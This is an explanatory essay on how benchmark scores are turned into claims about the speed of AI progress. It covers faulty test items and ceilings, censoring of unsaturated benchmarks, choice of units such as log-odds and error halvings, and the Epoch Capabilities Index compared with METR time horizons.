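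On SWE-bench Verified, some of the automated tests that check a model's repair are faulty. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, which looked less suspicious. If no correct solution could pass those 82 and every other problem were sound, the ceiling would be 84%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 77.2% would be 92% of it. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A plateau on this benchmark could therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of memorised solutions.

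Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house reviewers decided which questions to accept. They accepted 668 unchanged. Two groups of experts then independently proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, which yielded 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the team lacked the specialist knowledge.

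The change in scores after the revision is a better guide to the exam's original ceiling than the fraction 668/2,500, or 27%. That fraction is misleading because ten of the 19 kinds of defect that the team recorded concern the written solution, which isn't used in scoring. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up between 18% and 33% of the exam, so the original ceiling was between 67% and 82%.

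That estimate may be too low. The team used models' answers to help find suspect questions and propose repairs, and changing the answer key to match the models' most common answer raises their scores even if that answer is wrong. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The organisers estimated that 15.4% of questions are disputed, which would put the ceiling at about 85%. The best score that Stanford HAI reports for 2025 is 38.3%, well below all of these ceilings, so the exam was not saturated then.

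Error rates from audits are easy to misread. Stanford HAI gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figure comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a way to rank questions by how unusual the pattern of models' answers is, so that experts can check the most suspicious ones. Experts confirmed that 21 of the top 50 questions were invalid, a "Precision@50" of 42%. Those 21 are 1.6% of the roughly 1,300 questions in the test, though the true share may be higher because the count covers only the top 50. The confirmed errors lower the ceiling to about 98%, not to the 58% implied by applying the 42% rate to the whole test.

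### Tests that are still rising

Some tests have not reached a plateau when a study ends, so the analyst knows only that the rise takes longer than the time observed so far. This is censoring again, now at the end of the record. *SATzilla* (2011) uses the standard example of estimating how long people live when some of those in the data are still alive.

Leaving out tests that have not yet saturated makes progress look faster, because these are more likely to be the slow ones. For example, if five tests published on the same day saturate after 12, 18, 24, 48 and 72 months, the true average is 35 months. After 30 months, an analyst would have only the first three times, which average 18 months. Counting the other two tests as 30 months each would raise the average to only 23 months. But the analyst could already calculate the correct median, 24 months, because both remaining tests must take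 longer than that.

Recovering the average takes an assumption about the unfinished tests. If every test has the same chance of saturating in any given month, the estimate is the total time observed divided by the number of saturated tests:

(12 + 18 + 24 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 38 months

That is close to the true 35, though partly by luck, since there are only three dates. *SATzilla* describes another method, for predicting how long programs take to solve logic problems when researchers stop the slow runs at a time limit. The method first fits a model using the limit as the real duration of each stopped run. It then replaces each of those durations with the model's predicted duration for a run that exceeds the limit, refits the model, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

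Benchmarks appear at different times, which creates a further bias. A test published a year before the study ends has a known saturation date only if it saturated within 12 months, whereas a test published six years before could have taken up to six years. A chart of time to saturation by year of publication will therefore tend to slope downwards even if tests are not saturating any faster. Stanford HAI writes that tests intended to last for years now saturate in months. That may be right, but establishing it requires a count of the recent tests that have not saturated, as well as examples of fast saturation. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 57% of the tests released within the previous two years had not saturated.

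The usual corrections for censoring also assume that the reason a test's record stops is unrelated to how close the test was to saturation. Retirement often breaks this assumption, because developers tend to drop a test when the top scores bunch together. An analyst who treats such a test as unfinished will overestimate how much longer it would have taken to saturate, and so underestimate the rate of progress.

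## Units of improvement: percentage points, error rates and log-odds

Even when the start and end points are fixed, whether progress sped up can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 40% to 60% in one year and from 60% to 85% in the next. In percentage points, the second year was 1.25 times as fast as the first. Measured in halvings of the error rate, it was 2.4 times as fast. The ratio of the new score to the old one fell from 1.50 to 1.42, so by that measure progress slowed.

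AI companies have written such rates into their safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which requires "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and a plausible link to automated research. The paper describes benchmark scores as an imperfect basis for measuring the speed of progress objectively, but the only viable one for now. In the example above, the rate doubled in only one of the three units.

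### The units and one worked example

If p is the score as a fraction, the error rate is 1 − p. The score on test A rises from 40% to 60%, and the score on test B rises from 85% to 95%.

| Unit | Gain from p₁ to p₂ | Two gains that count as equal | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100 × (p₂ − p₁) | 40% to 60%, 75% to 95% | 20 | 10 |
| Ratio of scores | p₂ / p₁ | 10% to 20%, 40% to 80% | 1.50 | 1.12 |
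| Halvings of the error rate | log₂[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)] | 60% to 80%, 90% to 95% | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Log-odds | ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] | 50% to 75%, 75% to 90% | 0.81 | 1.21 |

Progress is greater on test A in percentage points and in the ratio of scores, but greater on test B in error halvings and log-odds. Test B has more error halvings because the error rate fell by two thirds there and by only one third on test A.

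A gain in log-odds combines the two ratios, since it equals ln(p₂/p₁) + ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]. The growth in successes and the fall in errors each contribute 0.41 for test A, but 0.11 and 1.10 respectively for test B. The gain comes almost entirely from growth in successes when scores are near 0% and from the fall in errors when they are near 100%.

Repeated improvement by a fixed factor soon leads to different scores depending on the unit. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes levels of AI autonomy, gives two rules for "exponential" progress from one level to the next. One multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and the other divides the shortfall from 100% by a fixed factor. If the starting score is 50% and the factor is 2.72, three steps lead to 73%, 88% and 95% under the odds rule, and to 82%, 93% and 98% under the shortfall rule.

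Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, which is a problem for tests where early models solve nothing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, moves such scores slightly away from 0% or 100% before converting them. The size of this adjustment greatly affects the measured gain. If an analyst replaces 0% with 0.1%, a rise to 1% is a gain of 2.3 in log-odds, but if they replace it with 0.01%, the gain is 4.6.

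The symmetry of log-odds, which makes a rise from 5% to 10% equal to one from 90% to 95%, is also optional. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the growth in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, among computing scale, shared technical progress and company-specific factors. It also reports results for asymmetric versions of log-odds, which treat the two ends of the range differently.

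Sometimes there is a good reason to pick one unit. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that design algorithms, includes tasks scored by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token (1 is perfect). One submission cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the distance to 1 on a linear scale but 30% on a logarithmic scale. The benchmark uses the logarithmic scale because results on other tasks in the set are already reported that way.

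### Correcting for guessing and for the ceiling

None of the formulas above allow for guessing or for wrong answer keys. The chance-corrected score does:

p′ = (p − g) / (c − g)

The rescaled score is (p − g)/(c − g), where p is the raw score, g is the chance floor and c is the ceiling, so guessing gives 0 and the best attainable score gives 1. Suppose the ceiling is 100% and a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its raw score is then p = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives the rescaled score, (p − g)/(1 − g).

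Suppose test A gives four answer options per question and test B gives none. Correcting for guessing lowers test A's scores from 40% and 60% to 20% and 47%, and raises its gain in log-odds from 0.81 to 1.25. That is more than test B's 1.21, so the order of the two tests reverses again. The correction leaves test A's 0.58 error halvings unchanged because it divides both error rates by 0.75.

A lower ceiling mostly affects the log-odds of scores near the top. If 3% of test B's answer keys are wrong and no model matches them, its ceiling is 97%, and its gain grows from 1.21 to 1.90 log-odds. The same ceiling on test A would raise its gain only from 1.25 to 1.28. So a few wrong keys can change which test shows faster progress in log-odds, and analysts rarely know the ceiling of a nearly saturated test precisely enough to rule this out.

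Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the floor correction used on the company's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The correction subtracts the guessing score and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100. Some tests need several floors. In *Raw results to normalized results*, Ilyasch2 asked how to convert scores on a reasoning test called MuSR, and the leaderboard's team advised setting a floor for each part. MuSR's murder mysteries, for example, have two choices, so their floor is 50%.

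The leaderboard's single floor of 10% for MMLU-Pro was too low because it assumed that every question had ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic found that 17% of the questions have only three to nine, which puts the true floor between 10.2% and 14%, depending on how many options those questions have. A raw score of 20% is corrected to 11% with a floor of 10%, but to 7% with a floor of 14%. At a raw score of 90%, the two floors give almost the same result.

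The formula also ignores partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, scores 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, as though the model knew a third of the answers. Scores below the floor become negative (Yi-34B-Chat's 15% on GPQA Diamond becomes −13%), and log-odds are undefined for negative scores.

### Which unit follows ability

The theoretical argument for log-odds comes from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

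1 / [1 + e^−(θ − b)]

The log-odds of a right answer are then θ − b, so one more unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds on every item, however hard it is. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the Elo rating system in chess uses the same equation with a different scale factor, and with an opponent in place of the test item. On Elo's scale, the uncorrected gain is 141 rating points on test A and 210 on test B.

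This argument applies to individual items. The log-odds of a whole test's score follow ability exactly only if all the items are equally hard. The next table compares such a test with a mixed one, in which half the items are two units easier and half are two units harder.

| Ability | Equal items: score | Equal items: log-odds | Mixed items: score | Mixed items: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
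| 1 | 73% | 1.00 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.00 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.00 | 86% | 1.83 |

On the mixed test, percentage points track ability more closely than log-odds do, with gains of 11, 13 and 12 points per unit of ability. The log-odds gains grow from 0.45 to 0.60 and 0.78, so an analyst using them would see acceleration although ability rose steadily. On the test with equal items, an analyst using percentage points would wrongly see a slowdown.

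*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale, allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. A wide spread of item difficulties means a low slope, and a gain in log-odds equals the slope times the gain in capability. If test A had a slope of 0.5 and test B a slope of 1, test A's uncorrected gain of 0.81 log-odds would represent 1.62 units of capability, and test B's gain of 1.21 would represent 1.21 units. Comparing gains between the tests therefore requires knowing their slopes, which can't be calculated from the two scores alone.

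One argument for using error rates is based on computing power. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers tasks in which a model must get a whole series of tokens right, and assumes that the model's loss per token falls as a power of the computation behind it. When errors are rare, the error rate is then roughly a constant times (computation)^−k, so every doubling of computation divides it by the same factor, 2^k. A developer with a growing budget therefore keeps pulling ahead of one with a fixed budget when progress is measured in error halvings, even though the gap in percentage points closes as both approach 100%.

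That makes error halvings convenient for forecasting scores from computing budgets. But the argument only relates error halvings to computation, and multiplying computation by the same factor does not necessarily produce the same gain in capability each time.

### Why scores are not an interval scale of capability

On an interval scale, one unit represents the same amount everywhere. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10; such comparisons require a ratio scale such as Kelvin. An ordinal scale shows only order. Saying that the rate of progress doubled means comparing two differences, which requires at least an interval scale.

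A benchmark score has equal units as a count of right answers, since each answer adds the same 1/N. It is harder to get from that count to the capability it is supposed to represent. Lewis splits this inference into two steps, from the score to the skill the test measures and from that skill to what people care about. A student who gets six of ten maths questions right is probably better at maths than a classmate who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first student 50% better. The ratio of their odds is 9 to 4, which still describes only their success at answering the questions.

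Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, locates much of the trouble in the choice of tasks. A typical benchmark is a mixed collection, and its designers decide how many items to include at each level of difficulty. A region with many items stretches small improvements into large score gains, while a region with few items compresses them. Three hypothetical models and two tests built from the same kinds of items show how far this can go:

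| Model | Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Test with 80 easy, 20 hard | Test with 20 easy, 80 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | 10% | 42% | 18% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 74% | 26% |
| Newest | 90% | 50% | 82% | 58% |

On the mostly easy test, the gains are 32 points and then 8, which looks like a slowdown. On the mostly hard test, they are 8 and then 32. Converting the scores to log-odds does not remove this difference, because the gains become 1.37 and then 0.47 on the mostly easy test, and 0.47 and then 1.37 on the mostly hard test.

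Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a formula for how the gap between two models' scores depends on the difficulty of a test's items. The gap is the average over those items of Δ(z), the difference between the models' success rates on items of difficulty z. The gaps on two tests with different item difficulties can differ by at most L × W, where L is the steepest rate at which Δ changes with difficulty and W is the average distance the difficulties of one test would have to move to match the other's.

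The team used item response theory to estimate item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, for most of them from the results of 12 language models of very different strength. It rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, then calculated W between the benchmark and one whose items are evenly spaced in difficulty. W was at least 0.10 for ten of the 25 benchmarks; it was 0.164 for Math-500 and 0.080 for GPQA Diamond. With L = 1, the gap between two models on GPQA Diamond could differ by up to 8 percentage points from their gap on the evenly spaced test.

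Benchmarks can have gaps, which are stretches of difficulty with no items. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the five widest gaps cover half the difficulty range, compared with 26% on GPQA Diamond. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a stretch no wider than the largest gap may go undetected, however often the test is repeated. The frontier could therefore appear to stand still while models improve.

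Evenly spaced items would not provide a neutral unit, however, because whether items are evenly spaced depends on the unit chosen for difficulty. Sun and colleagues show that even spacing is the safest default when nobody knows where on the difficulty scale two models differ, but they take that scale from the Rasch model or a version of it that allows for guessing. If the difficult end of that scale were stretched, the same items would no longer be evenly spaced.

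Researchers who evaluate search engines have had a similar dispute. One common measure, reciprocal rank, gives 1 if the first useful result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. Falling from first to second therefore lowers the score by 0.50, while falling from second to third lowers it by 0.17. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) argues that such measures are typically not interval scales because their values are unevenly spaced. It maps them onto evenly spaced values and finds that the original versions exaggerate the differences between measures. Alistair Moffat objected, and according to *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), his comment suggests that the argument overlooks the user's experience. If falling from first to second is really three times as bad for users as falling from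 second to third, the uneven steps are correct. The reply accepts that user satisfaction is the ultimate goal but maintains that the properties of the scale still matter.

### What can be measured anyway

The order of models on a test and the date on which the frontier crossed a given score are the same under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. Lags between groups of models also stay the same, and Lizka recommends using them. If one developer reaches every score nine months after another, the lag is nine months in any unit.

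Crossing dates alone do not establish acceleration. On GPQA Diamond, the best score rose from 60% to 80% in about half the time it took to rise from 40% to 60%. Calling that a speed-up assumes that the later 20 points represented more than about half as much progress as the earlier 20. This is much weaker than assuming that all points are equal, and an analyst can defend it without claiming to know exactly how much progress a point represents. Lewis similarly concedes that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger, even when they cannot say by how much.

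The ranking of models can change when the benchmark's problems change. Lizka describes two models on FrontierMath. The first solves about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% in the fourth, while the second solves 60% and 5%. The second model leads on the benchmark as a whole, but it would trail on a version with more than 57% of its problems in the fourth tier.

Other measures use familiar units, such as hours saved or money earned, but even these can lose their meaning in the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but squares the ratio of the human's count to the system's. If the human needed ten actions, a system that improves from 40 actions to 20 gains about 19 points on that level, while one that improves from 20 to 10 gains 75, although both halved their actions. Lizka also accepts time horizons, the length of task in human working time that a model can complete, as a fairly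 natural unit, but Lewis doubts that they are proportional to capability.

Lewis tentatively prefers money as the unit, because what customers will pay for a better model measures what the improvement is worth to them. It doesn't measure how much capability they are buying, and subsidised prices can distort it. Using a natural unit also doesn't justify extrapolating a trend. One reader of the essay noted that Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years if its current trend continued.

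The intended use can settle the unit where the test cannot. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts, with scientific discovery, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. Each of these uses corresponds to one of the formulas:

- For driving, the relevant quantity is the average number of trips per failure, 1/(1 − p). A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes failures ten times rarer, which is 3.3 error halvings.
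- For discovery, if checking an answer is cheap, it is the average number of attempts per success, 1/p. A rise from 0.1% to 1% cuts that from 1,000 to 100, so the ratio of scores is the natural unit.
- For office work in which a person redoes every failed task at the same cost, each additional success saves the same amount, and percentage points are correct.

By these standards, the improvement on test B was more progress towards safe driving, and the improvement on test A was more progress towards discovery and cheaper office work. This holds only if the test items resemble the real tasks. A model that fails 5% of exam questions about traffic rules could fail on far more or far less than 5% of its trips.

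## Common scales: capability indices and human task time

Two scores on a test show the change in log-odds but not the change in ability, because the slope relating the two differs between tests. Researchers have built common scales to address this. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many models' scores on many tests to give each model a single number. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people.

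### Why tests rise at different speeds

Both scales use the Rasch model from item response theory with one addition. Besides a model's ability C and a test's difficulty D, the formula contains a discrimination a, which is how steeply the score rises as ability rises:

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. If random guessing scores above zero or the highest achievable score is below 100%, the chance-corrected score is used instead of the raw score.

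The log-odds of the score are a(C − D). If ability grows by r units a year, the log-odds therefore grow by a × r a year. A score of 10% has log-odds of −2.197 and a score of 90% has log-odds of +2.197, which is a distance of 4.39. The rise time, meaning the time from 10% to 90%, is

rise time = 4.39 / (a × r)

If ability grows at the same rate, r = 1, in both cases, a test with a = 2 takes 2.2 years and a test with a = 4 takes 1.1 years. Scores rise fastest at the midpoint, at 50 and 100 percentage points a year respectively.

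Difficulty affects only when scores rise, so it does not appear in the formula. At r = 1, scores on a test that is two units harder rise two years later and take just as long to do so.

From one test's scores over time, we can estimate only the product a × r. A rise time of 1.1 years is consistent with a steep test (a = 4) and ability growing by one unit a year, or a shallower test (a = 2) and ability growing by two units a year. If scores on a science test rise from 10% to 90% in half the time they take on a reasoning test, scientific ability may have grown faster, or the science questions may just be closer together in difficulty.

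### Fitting models and tests together

Models that have taken several tests make it possible to separate the slopes from the growth in ability. Consider three hypothetical models and two tests:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 12% |
| B | 73% | 88% |
| C | Not tested | 98% |

A and B are 2 apart in log-odds on test X and 4 apart on test Y. Their difference in ability is the same on both tests, so test Y must be twice as steep. The scores determine only the ratio of the slopes, because doubling both slopes and halving all differences in ability would fit equally well. We therefore have to fix one slope by convention. If we set test X's slope to 2, A and B are one unit apart. Model C's log-odds on test Y are 2 higher than B's, which puts C half a unit above B. The formula then predicts that C would score 88% on test X, which it never took.

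Real scores do not fit exactly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the ECI, chooses the values of C, D and a that minimize the total squared error. It estimates 253 free values from 1,324 scores, which cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model has scores on at least four benchmarks. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

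These data are sparse compared with those from human testing. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a test for people may have hundreds of items that thousands of people have answered, while the ECI treats each of its roughly 50 benchmarks as a single item.

Difficulty estimates are especially unreliable for the hardest benchmarks. If no model does well on a benchmark, all its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where quite different difficulty values fit about equally well. The Rosetta Stone paper says that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

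### What an index point is worth

The paper sets its scale by assigning WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that pace, frontier scores would take eight years to rise from 10% to 90% on a test with WinoGrande's slope, and two years on a test with a slope of 4.

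The published index is anchored differently, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). These two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year. Epoch AI now estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. Over that period, the highest score rose from 136.6 (o1-mini) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026).

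Epoch gives a rate of 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. The two rates cover mostly different periods, because the non-reasoning records run from March 2023 to February 2025, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Index values are more useful when read alongside test scores, and Epoch AI pairs the two for mathematics tests in another table. On the school problems of GSM8K, LLaMA-7B got 11% at 96 points and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 90% at 122. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition, Llama 3.1-405B got 10% at 128 points and GPT-5 mini got 87% at 144. Although both tests measure mathematics, most of the rise in scores took 26 index points on GSM8K and 16 on OTIS Mock AIME, or 1.9 and 1.1 years at 14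 points a year.

Those figures come from one pair of models per test, and individual models can be far from the curve. O3-mini (medium setting) and Claude Opus 4.1 (without extended reasoning) both have an index value of 138.6, but o3-mini scored 64% on the mock competition and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%.

The fit is fairly good across all models, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Some errors are systematic. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The Rosetta Stone paper treats this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. This pattern also means that adding coding tests to the index would favour Claude.

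The index values are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current pace. For GPT-4, it runs from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lack intervals only because Epoch fixed their values.

Scores of older models can also change between editions. Claude Opus 4.1 had at most 140.6 points in Epoch's earlier table and has 144.4 in the later one. The anchors stayed the same, but Epoch added data and now fits the general index with a Bayesian model instead of least squares. Anyone calculating a rate should therefore take both end points from the same edition.

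### Why the domain indices rise at the same pace

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it says they cannot show which of these fields is progressing fastest.

This is because Epoch re-estimates only the models' abilities for mathematics and software engineering, using their scores in each domain. It takes the tests' slopes and difficulties from the general index, and those slopes already reflect the general pace of progress.

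Suppose that mathematical ability grows by two units a year and general ability by one, and that a mathematics test has a true slope of 2. The test's rise time, from 10% to 90%, is 4.39 / (2 × 2) = 1.1 years. The general fit assigns each model a single ability, which grows by one unit a year, so it has to give the test a slope of 4 to match that rise. When Epoch then uses that slope for the mathematics index, the same climb counts as 4.39 / 4 = 1.1 units. Since the models gained those units in 1.1 years, mathematical ability appears to grow by one unit a year, the same as general ability, because the fitted slope is twice the true one.

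Domain indices still show a model's position relative to others. For example, a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general index of 160. Domain indices can also show a sudden jump, or a developer's models moving from below to above average in one domain.

The general index contains hardly any cybersecurity tests, so for the cybersecurity index Epoch adds 34 and refits all the tests together before estimating abilities. Because this joint fit still gives each model a single ability, it can likewise account for faster growth in cybersecurity by giving the new tests steeper slopes.

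Comparing the pace of different domains takes a unit that does not come from the scores. Human working time is the main candidate.

### The time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon, usually for a 50% success rate, in four steps:

1. People complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and automatic checks decide whether it succeeded.
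3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon.

In step 3, the probability of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where h is the horizon and β is the slope per doubling of task length. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve gives 73% for half-hour tasks, 88% for 15-minute tasks and 27% for two-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at 23 minutes. Another model with the same horizon but β = 0.5 would reach 80% only for tasks of 9 minutes or less, so the 50% horizon alone doesn't show which tasks a model can do reliably.

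This is the same formula as the one behind the ECI, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. METR bases a task's difficulty on the time humans take to complete it, while Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores. METR also gives every model the whole set of tasks, so it does not need to link models through partly overlapping tests.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the series has gaps because METR skips some releases. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the other 19 because some were no longer available, some would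 have needed major changes to their harness, and some had never been near the frontier. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

The two scales largely agree on how models compare. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" fitted a straight line from index values to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. Using log-odds on GPQA Diamond instead of the index explained 75%, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but this is weak evidence because it covered only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than their average did, even though it consists of software tasks.

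The fitted line is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5's ability of 2.65 then corresponds to 181 minutes and GPT-4's 1.60 to just under four minutes, both close to METR's figures. Ability grows by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually. The doubling time is about five months in the paper's text, but 4.1 months by its formula.

Two scales can agree about the models and still give different rates of improvement. The next table calculates the annual pace between the same four models from the horizons that Lee lists and Epoch's index values.

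| Period | Minutes of horizon gained per year | Doublings of horizon per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 20 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (to August 2025) | 220 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (to February 2026) | 1,080 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

From the first period to the last, the pace of progress rose more than fiftyfold measured in minutes, roughly twofold measured in doublings, and barely at all measured in index points. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but that uncertainty can't explain why the columns differ for the earlier periods. To judge whether progress accelerated, an analyst has to decide which of these units, if any, is proportional to capability.

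### The assumed curve sets the size of a step

Lewis argues that none of them is. He objects that the ECI's units come from the choice of the logistic curve. On a test with a slope of 1, that curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% as one unit each. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% would make the second rise less than a third of the first. The two curves fit the scores about equally well. Lewis cites the Rosetta Stone researchers' own comparison, in which they explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

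He concedes that the choice of curve has little effect on the general trend, though it would change the distance between two neighbouring models more. The order of the models alone captures most of the index, since the correlation between index values and ranks is about 0.97.

The correlation with ranks offers limited reassurance, because the speed at which ranks rise depends on the release schedule. If a developer releases one much better model after half a year, the top rank rises by one, but if it releases the same improvement in 100 small steps over the same period, the top rank rises by 100.

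A harder problem is that the ECI uses the same curve for every benchmark, only shifted or stretched. Among tests with the same slope, a gain from 27% to 50% therefore represents about as much ability as a gain from 88% to 95%, whatever the subject. Lewis sees no reason why tests as different as coding and general knowledge should behave this way. If each test can have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models, and any transformation of the index that preserves this order fits equally well.

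The replies to the essay do not refute much of this. One commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Another argued that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, because a steady rise on an Elo-like scale is exponential improvement. That is true of the odds of success, which grow by a constant factor each year, but the factor depends on the test. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds by 7.4 on a test with a slope of 2, and by 55 on a test with a slope of 4. The equivalence therefore gives no single figure for how many times better a model has become.

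A third commenter objected that even temperature had no obvious scale at first. Thermometers that work by different physical principles match exactly only at the points where people set them to match. In this commenter's view, scientists and engineers accept a measure if it predicts the outcomes they care about, and they keep checking whether it still does. The index meets this standard to a modest extent, since it predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks. But horizons are themselves benchmark results, so this is little evidence that the index is useful outside tests.

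According to Lewis's description of its documentation, Epoch holds that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it. The Rosetta Stone paper offers some evidence on this. Its ranking of models broadly matches what users report, which supports the order of the scores but not the distances between them. In the paper's estimates, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was possibly double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, yet many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance.

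The paper suggests two explanations: users saw many intermediate models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the final step feel smaller, and the estimates for the oldest models rest on few scores. Lewis thinks the distances are simply products of the modelling assumptions. The current index starts in 2023, which avoids the oldest models but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Steeper tests and apparent speed-ups

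Benchmark discrimination has also changed over time. When Lewis ran Epoch's code, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards averaged about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, and about twice without the penalty on large values.

An analyst who ignored a rise in the typical slope would mistake steady progress for acceleration. Suppose ability grows by one unit a year and the typical slope rises from 2 to 3. The rise time then falls from 2.2 years to 1.5, and an analyst who still assumed a slope of 2 would conclude that ability was now growing by 1.5 units a year.

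The ECI avoids this mistake because it estimates a slope for each test. This correction is right only if the tests all follow the assumed curve and measure the same ability, and Lewis suspects that they do not. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models released at about the same time. These tests may have shifted the index towards what those models do best, so part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the tests. Whether progress really sped up is a separate statistical question that depends on both the fitted trend and the scale.

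He finds some support in other measures that Epoch used as a check. WeirdML, a single test with low discrimination, showed no acceleration. In a set of mathematics benchmarks, the acceleration looked smaller than in the full index. The only benchmark in that set from before 2024 had a discrimination 30% to 40% lower than the others.

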